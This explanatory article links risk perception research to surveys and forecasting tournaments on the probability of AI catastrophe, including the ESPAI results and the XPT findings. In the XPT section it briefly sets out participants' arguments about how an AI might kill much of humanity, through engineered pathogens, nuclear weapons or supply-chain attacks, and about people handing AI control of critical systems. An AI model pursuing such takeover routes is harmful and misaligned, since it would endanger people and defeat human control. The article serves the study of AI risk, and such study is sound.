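# Risk perception biases and estimates of AI catastrophe: AI researchers, safety researchers and the public

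## Risk perception research and the argument drawn from it

Risk perception is the branch of psychology that studies how people judge the danger of things like nuclear power, pesticides, handguns and vaccines, and why their judgments often depart from accident statistics. People now cite its findings in a dispute over how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or the death of a large share of humanity. Some AI scientists, company leaders and forecasters think the chance is substantial, while others put it at a small fraction of one percent. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check the estimates against past cases. Some sceptics look instead at the psychology of the people who give high estimates, and argue that a new, strange and horrifying danger would seem likely to them whether or not it was.

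### How psychologists measure perceived risk

Risk perception research developed in the 1970s around the conflict over nuclear power. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr plotted the risks of various activities against their benefits and found that society seemed to tolerate more risk from voluntary activities, such as sailing one's own boat, than from involuntary ones. Lennart Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, describes Starr's paper as flawed in ways that prompted others to do better. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked people directly how much risk they would tolerate, which began what psychologists call the psychometric paradigm.

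In a study of this kind, people rate a few dozen hazards for overall riskiness and then on a list of traits, usually nine: whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, whether those exposed understand the risk, whether scientists do, whether those exposed can control it, whether it is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how fatal it is. The researchers average the answers across all participants to get one number per hazard for each trait.

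Many of the traits rise and fall together. Risks that people run voluntarily, for example, also tend to strike them as well known and controllable. Factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many correlated measures with a few underlying ones, reduces the nine traits to two. The dread factor gathers the catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable and involuntary. The unknown factor gathers the new, the unobservable, the delayed and whatever science does not yet understand. Every hazard then has a score on each factor, and the last step is a regression:

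perceived risk = a + b × (dread score) + c × (unknown score) + error

The equation's fit, R², is the share of the variation in perceived risk that the two scores explain. *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2005) uses correlations published in 1985 to estimate it at about 50 to 61 percent for three groups of lay people. Dread accounts for most of that share. Paul Slovic's review *Perception of risk* (1987) reported that the higher a hazard scores on the dread factor, the more people want its risks reduced and strictly regulated. The 2005 paper found something similar for 83 environmental hazards, where six factors explained 94 percent of the variation in average riskiness and 76 percent of the variation in average views on whether regulation was too strict.

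Nuclear power was the standard example. For *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein had members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a local club and risk experts rate the risk of thirty activities and technologies. Participants gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so 200 meant twenty times as risky. The League members and the students rated nuclear power the riskiest. It also scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable trait.

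Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, later confirmed the importance of dread using a much larger data set, with ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence. The nine traits predicted 81.8 percent of the variation in average perceived risk. One component resembling dread dominated, while newness and being unknown did not form a clearly separate factor. Claims that people fear AI because it is unfamiliar therefore have weaker support than claims about dread.

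### Affect, familiarity and affiliation

Dread depends on the characteristics of the hazard. *Risk Perception* (Siegrist and Árvai, 2020) reviews forty years of research on those characteristics, on the people who perceive hazards, and on the mental shortcuts they use. Most of the other biases that enter the AI dispute come from research on the last two topics.

The affect heuristic is the mental shortcut of judging both the risk and the benefit of something from one overall feeling about it. The more people like something, the safer and more useful it seems to them. In survey data, the heuristic appears as a negative correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. Researchers have found this correlation for many technologies and have also produced it in experiments.

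The unknown factor implies that familiarity lowers perceived risk. Someone who works with a technology every day and sees nothing go wrong may underestimate its danger, while a newcomer may overestimate it. *Are the robots taking over?* (2024) makes the related proposal that people's perceptions of AI depend on how close they are to the technology, how much they know about it and how the media frame it.

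Affiliation bias is the tendency of people to judge risks in line with the interests or outlook of their employer or professional community. It can occur without dishonesty, because people choose employers whose work they think acceptable and then spend their days among colleagues who agree.

### Sjöberg's criticism and the reply

Sjöberg argued for years that the psychometric model explains far less than its reputation suggests. His main objection was that averaging ratings across people inflates the model's fit. Suppose that traits account for half of the variation in one person's ratings of different hazards, and that the other half is peculiar to that person. Averaging over 30 people cuts the variance of the peculiar part to a thirtieth, so R² rises from 50 percent to 1/(1 + 1/30), or about 97 percent, even though each person's ratings are no more predictable than before. With individuals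 as the unit of analysis, Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, put the model's explanatory value at only around 20 percent.

Willis, Fischhoff and colleagues replied that the critics had changed two things at once. The classic studies compare hazards to explain why nuclear power seems riskier than skiing, while most studies of individuals compare people to explain why one person thinks nuclear power is riskier than another does. To separate the two changes, the team had 30 lay people rate 34 environmental hazards on 17 traits and ran the analysis in all four combinations. The figures give the share of variation in overall riskiness that the traits explained.

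| | Comparing hazards | Comparing people |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged ratings | 81% | 66% |
| Separate analyses, mean result | 62% | 48% |

Averaging inflates the fit, but a good part of the drop that Sjöberg reported comes from the change of question. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, repeated the exercise in Santiago, Chile, with more conventional hazards, and found that averaging and the change of question had effects of similar size. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) likewise reports that the classic factors explain individuals' risk perceptions better than earlier work had suggested.

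The reply is fair, though the 48 percent figure probably overstates how much the model explains. With three predictors and 30 data points, chance alone yields an R² of about 10 percent, and other studies that compared people's views of a single hazard mostly found between 20 and 30 percent. When Slovic and his co-workers reanalysed their own data in this way, the correlation between dread and riskiness fell from 0.68 to an average of 0.19, or about 4 percent of the variation. This matters for AI because the dispute is largely between people judging the same hazard. Dread may help explain why the public ranks AI above bicycles, but it is much less able to explain why one machine learning professor puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent and a colleague puts it at 0.1 percent.

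Sjöberg also thinks that dread is probably a consequence of perceived risk rather than a cause of it. People convinced by an argument that AI may well kill everyone will dread it, so dread and high estimates will appear together in surveys even if dread did nothing to produce the estimates.

Finally, he disputes the idea that experts judge risk objectively. In *Rating the Risks*, the experts' judgments closely followed annual deaths and were unrelated to any of the nine traits. Willis and colleagues put the fit of the two factors for experts at about 4 percent. But the study had only 15 experts, of mixed background, according to *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002), which found no other earlier study that had tested whether experts judge the size of risks more accurately than lay people. *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments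 of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed all nine studies comparing the two groups and found little evidence that experts judged risk differently or better.

In his own studies of specialists in particular fields, Sjöberg found that their judgments had much the same structure as the public's, with one exception. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (Sjöberg, 2006) reports that experts responsible for managing a risk judge it to be drastically smaller than the public does. Nuclear engineers rated nuclear power far safer than the public did but agreed with the public about radon. Food experts showed the same pattern for the food risks they managed. The experts may still have been right about their own fields and the public wrong, since a difference between their ratings does not show which side is mistaken.

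### Worry, riskiness and probability

Polls and surveys often conflate worry, judged riskiness and stated probability. Worry is how troubled someone feels about a prospect. Judged riskiness is a rating, such as an answer to Hussain and colleagues' question, "How risky or safe is the following?" A stated probability is a number attached to a defined event, ideally with a date. A person can, without contradiction, give an AI catastrophe a 2 percent chance, rate AI as extremely risky and lose sleep over it, while someone who gives it a 20 percent chance can worry less.

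Psychometric research has mainly tried to explain how risky people judge things to be, and those judgments should take into account how bad the outcome would be. Lay people in *Rating the Risks* rated nuclear power as much riskier than one would expect from its yearly deaths, and Slovic and his co-authors attributed much or all of the gap to its potential for disaster. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment of the time, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and that the odds against it in the coming year were about two million to one. The respondents may have badly overestimated the size of a disaster. But they were asked how bad such a year would be, so their answers are not estimates of how likely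 it was.

Sjöberg goes further, arguing that perceived risk depends on how severe the consequences are, and that probability hardly matters once it passes a quite low threshold. If that is right, a high riskiness rating is poor evidence of a high probability. People also usually rate a risk to others as larger than the same risk to themselves, and they seem to answer for others when the question does not specify who is at risk.

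In a recent survey, academic AI experts rated AI developments as more likely than the public did, but also as less risky and more beneficial. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 short scenarios, from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". Many of the scenarios were pleasant, so the experts' higher likelihood ratings are weak evidence of how probable they thought harm was. But inferring likelihood from the riskiness ratings alone would have wrongly suggested that the experts thought the developments less likely than the public did.

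A high riskiness rating is not in itself an error when the hazard could kill everyone. A sceptic needs to show that dread has raised the probability people state, and most of the classic evidence does not address this.

### The sceptical argument in premises

Versions of the argument circulate in several forms. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares public unease about AI with earlier reactions to nuclear fission and genetic engineering, and blames an aversion to the new and uncertain. The Batch's *The psychology of AI doom*, a letter in an AI newsletter, concentrates on knowledgeable people who warn of extinction, and argues that some AI scientists and developers have direct incentives to create fear. Laid out in full, the version that rests on risk perception research runs like this:

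1. An AI catastrophe has the traits that raise perceived risk. It would be deadly, vast, involuntary and beyond control, and it would come from a technology that is new and that science only partly understands.
2. The people who give high estimates respond to those traits by more than the traits bear on the real probability.
3. No other influence pushes their estimates down by as much.
4. Therefore their estimates are too high.

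This is a debunking argument, which gives a reason to put less weight on a belief because of how people came to hold it, without direct evidence that the belief is false. The conclusion does not follow without premise 3, which is easy to leave out. Biases can also run the other way. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents biases as impairing the assessment of AI risk and, according to its title, adding to the danger. Even if all three premises hold, they establish only the direction of the error, not how far to correct for it.

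One premise can also hold for a group while the other fails. The experts in *Rating the Risks* gave nuclear power much the same trait ratings as the lay groups did, agreeing that it was dreaded, catastrophic and involuntary, but these traits had no bearing on how risky they judged it. For them, the counterpart of premise 1 was true and that of premise 2 was false. For the public and AI, premise 1 may itself be false, since many people who say that AI worries them seem to be thinking of something more ordinary. University of Zurich researchers found that people fear for their jobs more than for humanity's survival. In message tests with 1,063 respondents, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising people in every demographic group.

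### What each bias predicts for five groups

Five groups supply most of the estimates. AI researchers publish or work in machine learning, whatever they think of its dangers. Builders lead or work for the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. Safety researchers work mainly on preventing severe harm from AI, and those employed by these companies are also builders. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions, mostly geopolitical. The public is everyone else. The groups differ in what they know, what they like and who pays them, so evidence that one group is biased does not show that another is.

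The table shows the error each bias would produce in a group's estimates of AI catastrophe if the bias affected that group. These predictions come from the general research and are not based on what the groups actually say.

| Group | Dread | Affect | Familiarity | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Too high, if they judge as lay people do; no error, if they resemble the 1979 experts | Too low, for those who like their field | Too low | Too low, if danger reflects badly on the field |
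| Builders | As for AI researchers | Too low, with benefits overrated | Too low | Too low, as with nuclear engineers; too high, if alarm serves the company |
| Safety researchers | Too high | Too high for those who dislike AI, too low for those who admire it | Too low for systems they handle daily | Too high, from a community built around the danger; too low, from an AI company as employer |
| Superforecasters | Slightly too high at most, if they reason from past frequencies | Little error either way | Too high, if AI is strange to them | Little from employers; too low, if their community distrusts dramatic forecasts |
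| The public | Too high, more surely for riskiness than for probability | Too high for those who dislike AI, too low for those who like it | Too high at first, less so as use spreads | Little on average |

The sceptical argument is strongest for the public, because dread and unfamiliarity should both raise their estimates. It is weaker for people who build AI. Their liking for the technology, daily contact with it and responsibility for managing its risks should all make their estimates too low, and Sjöberg's engineers and food experts are a fair precedent for the effect of responsibility. To discount a builder's high estimate, a sceptic has to appeal to dread or argue that frightening the public is good for business.

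In some cells, the bias could push estimates up or down. It can explain a high estimate and a low one equally well, so it gives no reason to distrust either until someone finds out which way it pushes estimates in that group.

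## What surveys of AI researchers found

The best-known estimates by AI researchers come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, or ESPAI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has led it four times since 2016. The survey's 5 percent figure comes from a question that covered more than human extinction, and the answers ranged very widely. People often quote it as the typical AI researcher's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI.

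The figure also describes opinion in October 2023, when the third round took place. Grace ran a fourth in 2024 and wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, dated October 2025, that its results were coming soon. There are signs that researchers have become more cautious since 2023. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35 percent said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, while 38 percent chose faster progress. The comparison is loose, because the 2023 question concerned AI progress in general and had no option to stop. Support for slowing down also doesn't show how likely researchers think extinction is, since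 someone can want a slower pace because of job losses or misinformation and still think extinction very unlikely.

### Who took part

For the 2016 and 2022 rounds of ESPAI, the team contacted researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the second round as a rerun of the first with almost identical questions. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the previous year's authors at these conferences, and 738 people took part, a response rate of 17 percent.

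The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, was much larger. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) added three more conferences and a journal, collected about 21,800 names, and found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15 percent) answered at least one question. A peer-reviewed version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published under the same title in October 2025, covers both the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

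The respondents had recently published at selective venues, and half had worked in their area of AI for five years or less. Only 10.3 percent said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues point out that their participants are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

### The risk questions and the answers

Every participant in 2023 got a general question about high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants had to assume it would eventually exist and divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Most gave some weight to both ends.

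Participants also got one of three more direct questions, assigned at random. Each asked what probability participants put on a particular cause leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In two, the cause was "future AI advances", and one of these added a time limit, "within the next 100 years". In the third, the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

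| Question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean | Answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Inability to control AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |

All of these estimates are meant to cover both extinction and outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. Nobody can tell from the answers how much of the 5 percent each accounts for.

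The time limit made little difference. Respondents either put most of the risk within the next century or paid little attention to the date.

Researchers asked about catastrophe through loss of control gave higher answers than those asked about AI catastrophe in general, even though the first is one kind of the second and so cannot be more likely. The means differed by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The much smaller 2022 samples differed in the same direction. Naming a route to disaster probably makes the disaster easier to imagine. Uncontrollability is also one of the traits in the dread factor, so dread may have raised the answers. The medians make the effect look larger than it is. The median doubled from 5 to 10 percent because the share answering 10 percent or more rose from 47 to 51 percent, passing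 the halfway mark.

The mean on the general question was only 9 percent, which is odd in a different way. Participants had to assume that machines would surpass people at everything, which should raise the risk if anything. The format is a likely reason for the low mean. Someone with no idea what to expect might answer 50 percent to a direct question, but would put 20 percent on each outcome when dividing 100 percent among five.

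The median estimate for extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent between the last two rounds and the share answering 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. The medians on the direct questions were also the same in 2022 and 2023. Meanwhile, the year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047 in a little over a year. If the estimates of catastrophe came from detailed reasoning about how AI will develop, one might expect such a large change to have shifted them. Respondents may think the danger does not depend on the date, or they may use "5 percent" as a conventional way of saying that something is unlikely but should not be ignored.

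Other teams have found somewhat lower figures. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019, whose median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. In a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguistics researchers by Michael and colleagues, 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. This result is hard to convert into a probability, because one person might call a 1 percent chance plausible and another might not. Grace and colleagues, who summarise both surveys, consider their own results broadly in line with earlier ones, though they acknowledge that the earlier results differ substantially from each other.

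### Why the mean is three times the median

On the first direct question, the median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. Nobody can answer below zero, while the high answers can run all the way to 100, so a minority with high estimates pulls the mean up and leaves the median alone. Ten invented answers show how this works:

0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80

These answers have a median of 5 and a mean of 16.4, close to the real figures. The two highest answers make up almost three quarters of the total. Changing the 80 to 30 would lower the mean to 11.4 without affecting the median. The real answers were about as spread out, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points and the middle half spanning 19 points.

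A median of 5 percent means that at least half of the respondents answered 5 percent or less and at least half answered 5 percent or more. It does not mean that most researchers gave answers near 5 percent, or that one researcher in twenty expects a catastrophe. Because 47 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more, the median would have been higher if only a few more had done so.

The median and the mean suit different purposes. The median is the middle respondent's answer and is unaffected by how high the high answers are. The mean is the probability one would arrive at by picking a respondent at random and trusting that person completely. It counts the high answers in full, including any 50 percent that means "I don't know". Quoting either figure alone leaves out the disagreement among respondents, which is the survey's most secure finding.

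Both numbers are guesses rather than measurements of the risk. In the introduction to its 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts told participants that many questions involved substantial uncertainties and asked for their current best guesses. Such guesses can depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, which is nearly the same event, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues treat effects of this kind as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They add that lay people in another study gave much lower estimates of AI risk after seeing example odds of rare events, and that their own participants might be subject to a similar effect.

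### What researchers name when nobody prompts them

Researchers at University College London instead used open-ended questions to ask AI researchers what worries them about AI, and extinction rarely came up. This is compatible with the ESPAI results, and it does not show that ESPAI gave researchers the idea or that they do not really believe in the risk.

When asked what worries them, people name what comes to mind first, which tends to be something that is already happening or seems nearly certain to happen. A researcher who is sure that AI will spread false information and gives extinction a 5 percent chance will probably write about false information if there is room for only one or two worries. If asked directly about extinction, the same researcher will answer 5 percent without having changed their mind. The extinction risk might still matter more than false information, since a 5 percent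 chance of losing everyone is an enormous expected loss.

ESPAI contains evidence for this explanation. In 2023, the team showed 1,345 participants eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86 percent calling for substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79 percent. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly came seventh by the share of participants calling for extreme concern. Participants ranked more ordinary harms above this catastrophe even though the survey described it to them. The same body of researchers gave median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent for extinction or disempowerment.

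The results of open-ended questions also depend on how someone sorts the answers. A reply such as "we won't be able to control it" could be classed as extinction, loss of control or general safety, and that choice affects the count for extinction. ESPAI avoids this problem by naming the outcome in the question, but this also suggests the outcome to respondents.

The open answers still help explain how researchers arrive at their estimates. If extinction seldom comes to mind, constant fear of it is a poor explanation for the 5 percent figure. But then many researchers were also estimating the probability of something they had seldom thought about, in a survey that took about 15 minutes. Such estimates, whether high or low, deserve less weight than considered forecasts.

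### Whether worried researchers were likelier to respond

One criticism, published in *Scientific American*, is that researchers who already worry about AI are more likely to fill in a survey about its future. In 2023, 15 percent of the invited authors responded, and 38 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. Based on these figures alone, the share among all invited authors could be anywhere from about 6 percent, if every non-respondent disagreed, to about 91 percent, if every non-respondent agreed.

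Less extreme assumptions are more useful. Let *s* be the share of respondents who give high answers, and suppose that people with such views are *k* times as likely to respond as everyone else. The share among everyone invited is then

p = s / (s + k(1 − s))

If worried researchers were twice as likely to respond, the 38 percent would shrink to 23 percent, which is still a large minority. The median is more sensitive to this bias, and a moderate amount would bring it below 5 percent. About 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, but that share would fall below half if researchers with that view were more than about 1.4 times as likely to respond as others.

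Grace and colleagues took several steps to prevent such a bias. Their invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They offered participants $50 or an equivalent reward, which gives people without strong views a reason to take part, and sent at least four reminders. On average, 96 percent of participants who saw an opinion question answered it. The precautions were incomplete because the e-mails named some of the team and linked to earlier rounds of the survey, which had received a lot of publicity.

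The team also used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66 percent as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia 84 percent as likely. Most of these imbalances seem harmless. The median on the extinction questions was 5 percent in both industry and academia. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59 percent gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5 percent or more, almost the same as in the whole sample. Respondents who had studied in Asia had a higher median on the extinction questions, 10 percent, so having too few of them would make the overall figure too low. Respondents with twenty years or more in their field were somewhat less concerned,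 with 48 percent giving extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5 percent or more.

These comparisons cover careers and demographics, but the criticism is about beliefs, and nobody knows what the non-respondents believe. The best indirect evidence is that, on the extinction questions, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9 percent, and those who had thought little about it gave 5 percent. Even if the survey attracted far too many people interested in the subject, removing them all would leave the median at 5 percent. The remaining possibility is that, among people with little interest in the subject, the worried ones were more likely to reply. This is less plausible, but the data do not rule it out.

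Other answers also suggest that the survey did not mainly attract people frightened of AI. Fifty-five percent of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", and more of them wanted faster progress than slower.

### Whether the sponsor shaped the questions

The second part of the same criticism is that an organisation with a stake in the subject wrote the questions. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund work on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, paid for the research. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace attributes much of the doubt about the survey's methods to misunderstandings and concedes that her team's first account of the 2022 round was terse.

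If a survey team has an interest in the result, that is a reason to inspect its questions. Other researchers can do so here because the team has published the full questionnaire and the anonymised data. It also registered the 2023 analysis in advance, which limits the scope for picking out convenient results afterwards. The general question is balanced, with "rapid growth in human flourishing" as its example of a good outcome and extinction as its example of a bad one. That question and most of the others date from 2016, though the team added several new ones in 2023, including some about possible risks.

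The three direct questions are easier to fault than the balanced one. They mention only terrible outcomes and give no examples of other rare events to help people judge small probabilities. The higher answers to the question about control also show that a few words can change the results. But even without the direct questions, a sceptic would still have to explain the balanced one, which mentioned extinction only as an example in the last of five categories. The median for that category was still 5 percent.

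## What forecasting tournaments found for experts, superforecasters and the public

ESPAI's respondents gave quick guesses on a subject that many of them had seldom thought about. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, has instead had experts and superforecasters spend weeks or months on a shared set of questions, write out their reasons and argue with people who disagree. Their estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe mostly didn't converge, which suggests that haste and ignorance of the other side's case aren't the main reasons the estimates differ so much.

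### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or threats to humanity in general, and many of them had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams drawn from their own group, then in teams that mixed experts with superforecasters. In the fourth stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. Participants also competed for prizes for good written reasoning, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute.

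The organisers could easily reward accuracy on questions that resolved in 2024 but not on those that resolve in 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of other experts and superforecasters, and those who best predicted the others' forecasts got the highest scores. Someone who expects the others to be careful and well informed has a reason to study the evidence, because it helps predict their answers. The method works less well when everyone knows that the groups disagree, because it then rewards knowing what each group believes.

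The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. Neither definition covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, which ESPAI's questions included. The medians come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
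|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', while their median for 2100 is about eight times as high. The 2030 ratio is unreliable because the probabilities are so small, and few people have a considered view on whether an event has a one-in-ten-thousand or a one-in-a-million chance. But the ratio for catastrophe also falls, from 35 for 2030 to less than 6 for 2100, so at least part of the disagreement seems to be about timing.

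The superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but thought extinction from AI was five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks.

The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about catastrophic risk overall, as well as about AI. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, said that experts of all kinds put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6 percent, while superforecasters put it at 1 percent. For the death of a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20 and 9 percent. Karger added that nobody yet knows how to get good forecasts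 of very unlikely events, so all of these numbers could be too high or too low.

The organisers also surveyed educated members of the public, whose estimates of the risk of extinction from AI varied so much with how the question was asked that no single median represents them.

In their written reasoning, teams disagreed most about whether advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it could plausibly kill so many people. Those with low forecasts thought the logistics would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. They also expected people to defend themselves and to keep AI away from critical systems. Those with high forecasts replied that there are many possible routes, such as engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and that an AI might need to succeed only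 once. They thought people would give AI control of critical systems because it would be so efficient.

### Why the debate changed few minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result would prove them wrong. As support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. The overestimate does count against these participants, who seem to have mistaken their own circle's opinion for the general one. The contrast between near and distant dates is weaker evidence of bias, because an unbiased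 person who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

Participants who were good at predicting others' forecasts also tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth on reciprocal scoring, only five people, had a median of 3 percent for catastrophe by 2100 and 0.24 percent for extinction, compared with 12 and 3 percent for AI experts as a whole. The pattern could also arise even if the participants with lower estimates had no better judgment. People guess what others think partly from what they think themselves, and since superforecasters mostly gave low numbers, anyone who shared their view would have predicted them well. As Hadshar acknowledges, the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time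 discussing forecasts with one another. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts.

### Who was right about the questions that have resolved

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute scored the forecasts on these questions in September. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results. Four of the questions concerned AI performance: on MATH, a set of competition problems; on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects; on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts; and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each question.

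| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. On each of the four questions, the experts had given the actual outcome between two and four times the probability that superforecasters gave it. Together, the results favour the experts' picture of AI progress by perhaps 3 or 4 to 1, which is little more than a single question would provide. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent. They are far from independent, because all four came out as they did due to the rapid improvement of language models.

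For climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress, and the experts were further off. Experts predicted that direct air capture plants would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts apparently expect more change than superforecasters do, whatever the technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

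Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The educated public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend.

The organisers had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the long-term risks. The results therefore don't support the claim that people who fear AI are poor forecasters in general, or the claim that better forecasters are more worried. Most of the resolved questions were also unrelated to AI, and the four that were related measured what AI systems can do, not whether they will harm anyone.

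Later forecasts have erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions from the previous 18 months with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. Experts did somewhat better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. AI researchers made one of the larger errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

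### The adversarial collaboration

Some readers of the XPT results objected that superforecasters had never really absorbed the case for AI risk. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put extinction from AI below 1 percent in the XPT and defended that view well. They also recruited eleven concerned participants, whom they expected to give an existential catastrophe more than a 10 percent chance. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested many of these people. Because the organisers chose both groups for their views, the gap between their medians reflects that selection and doesn't measure how common either view is.

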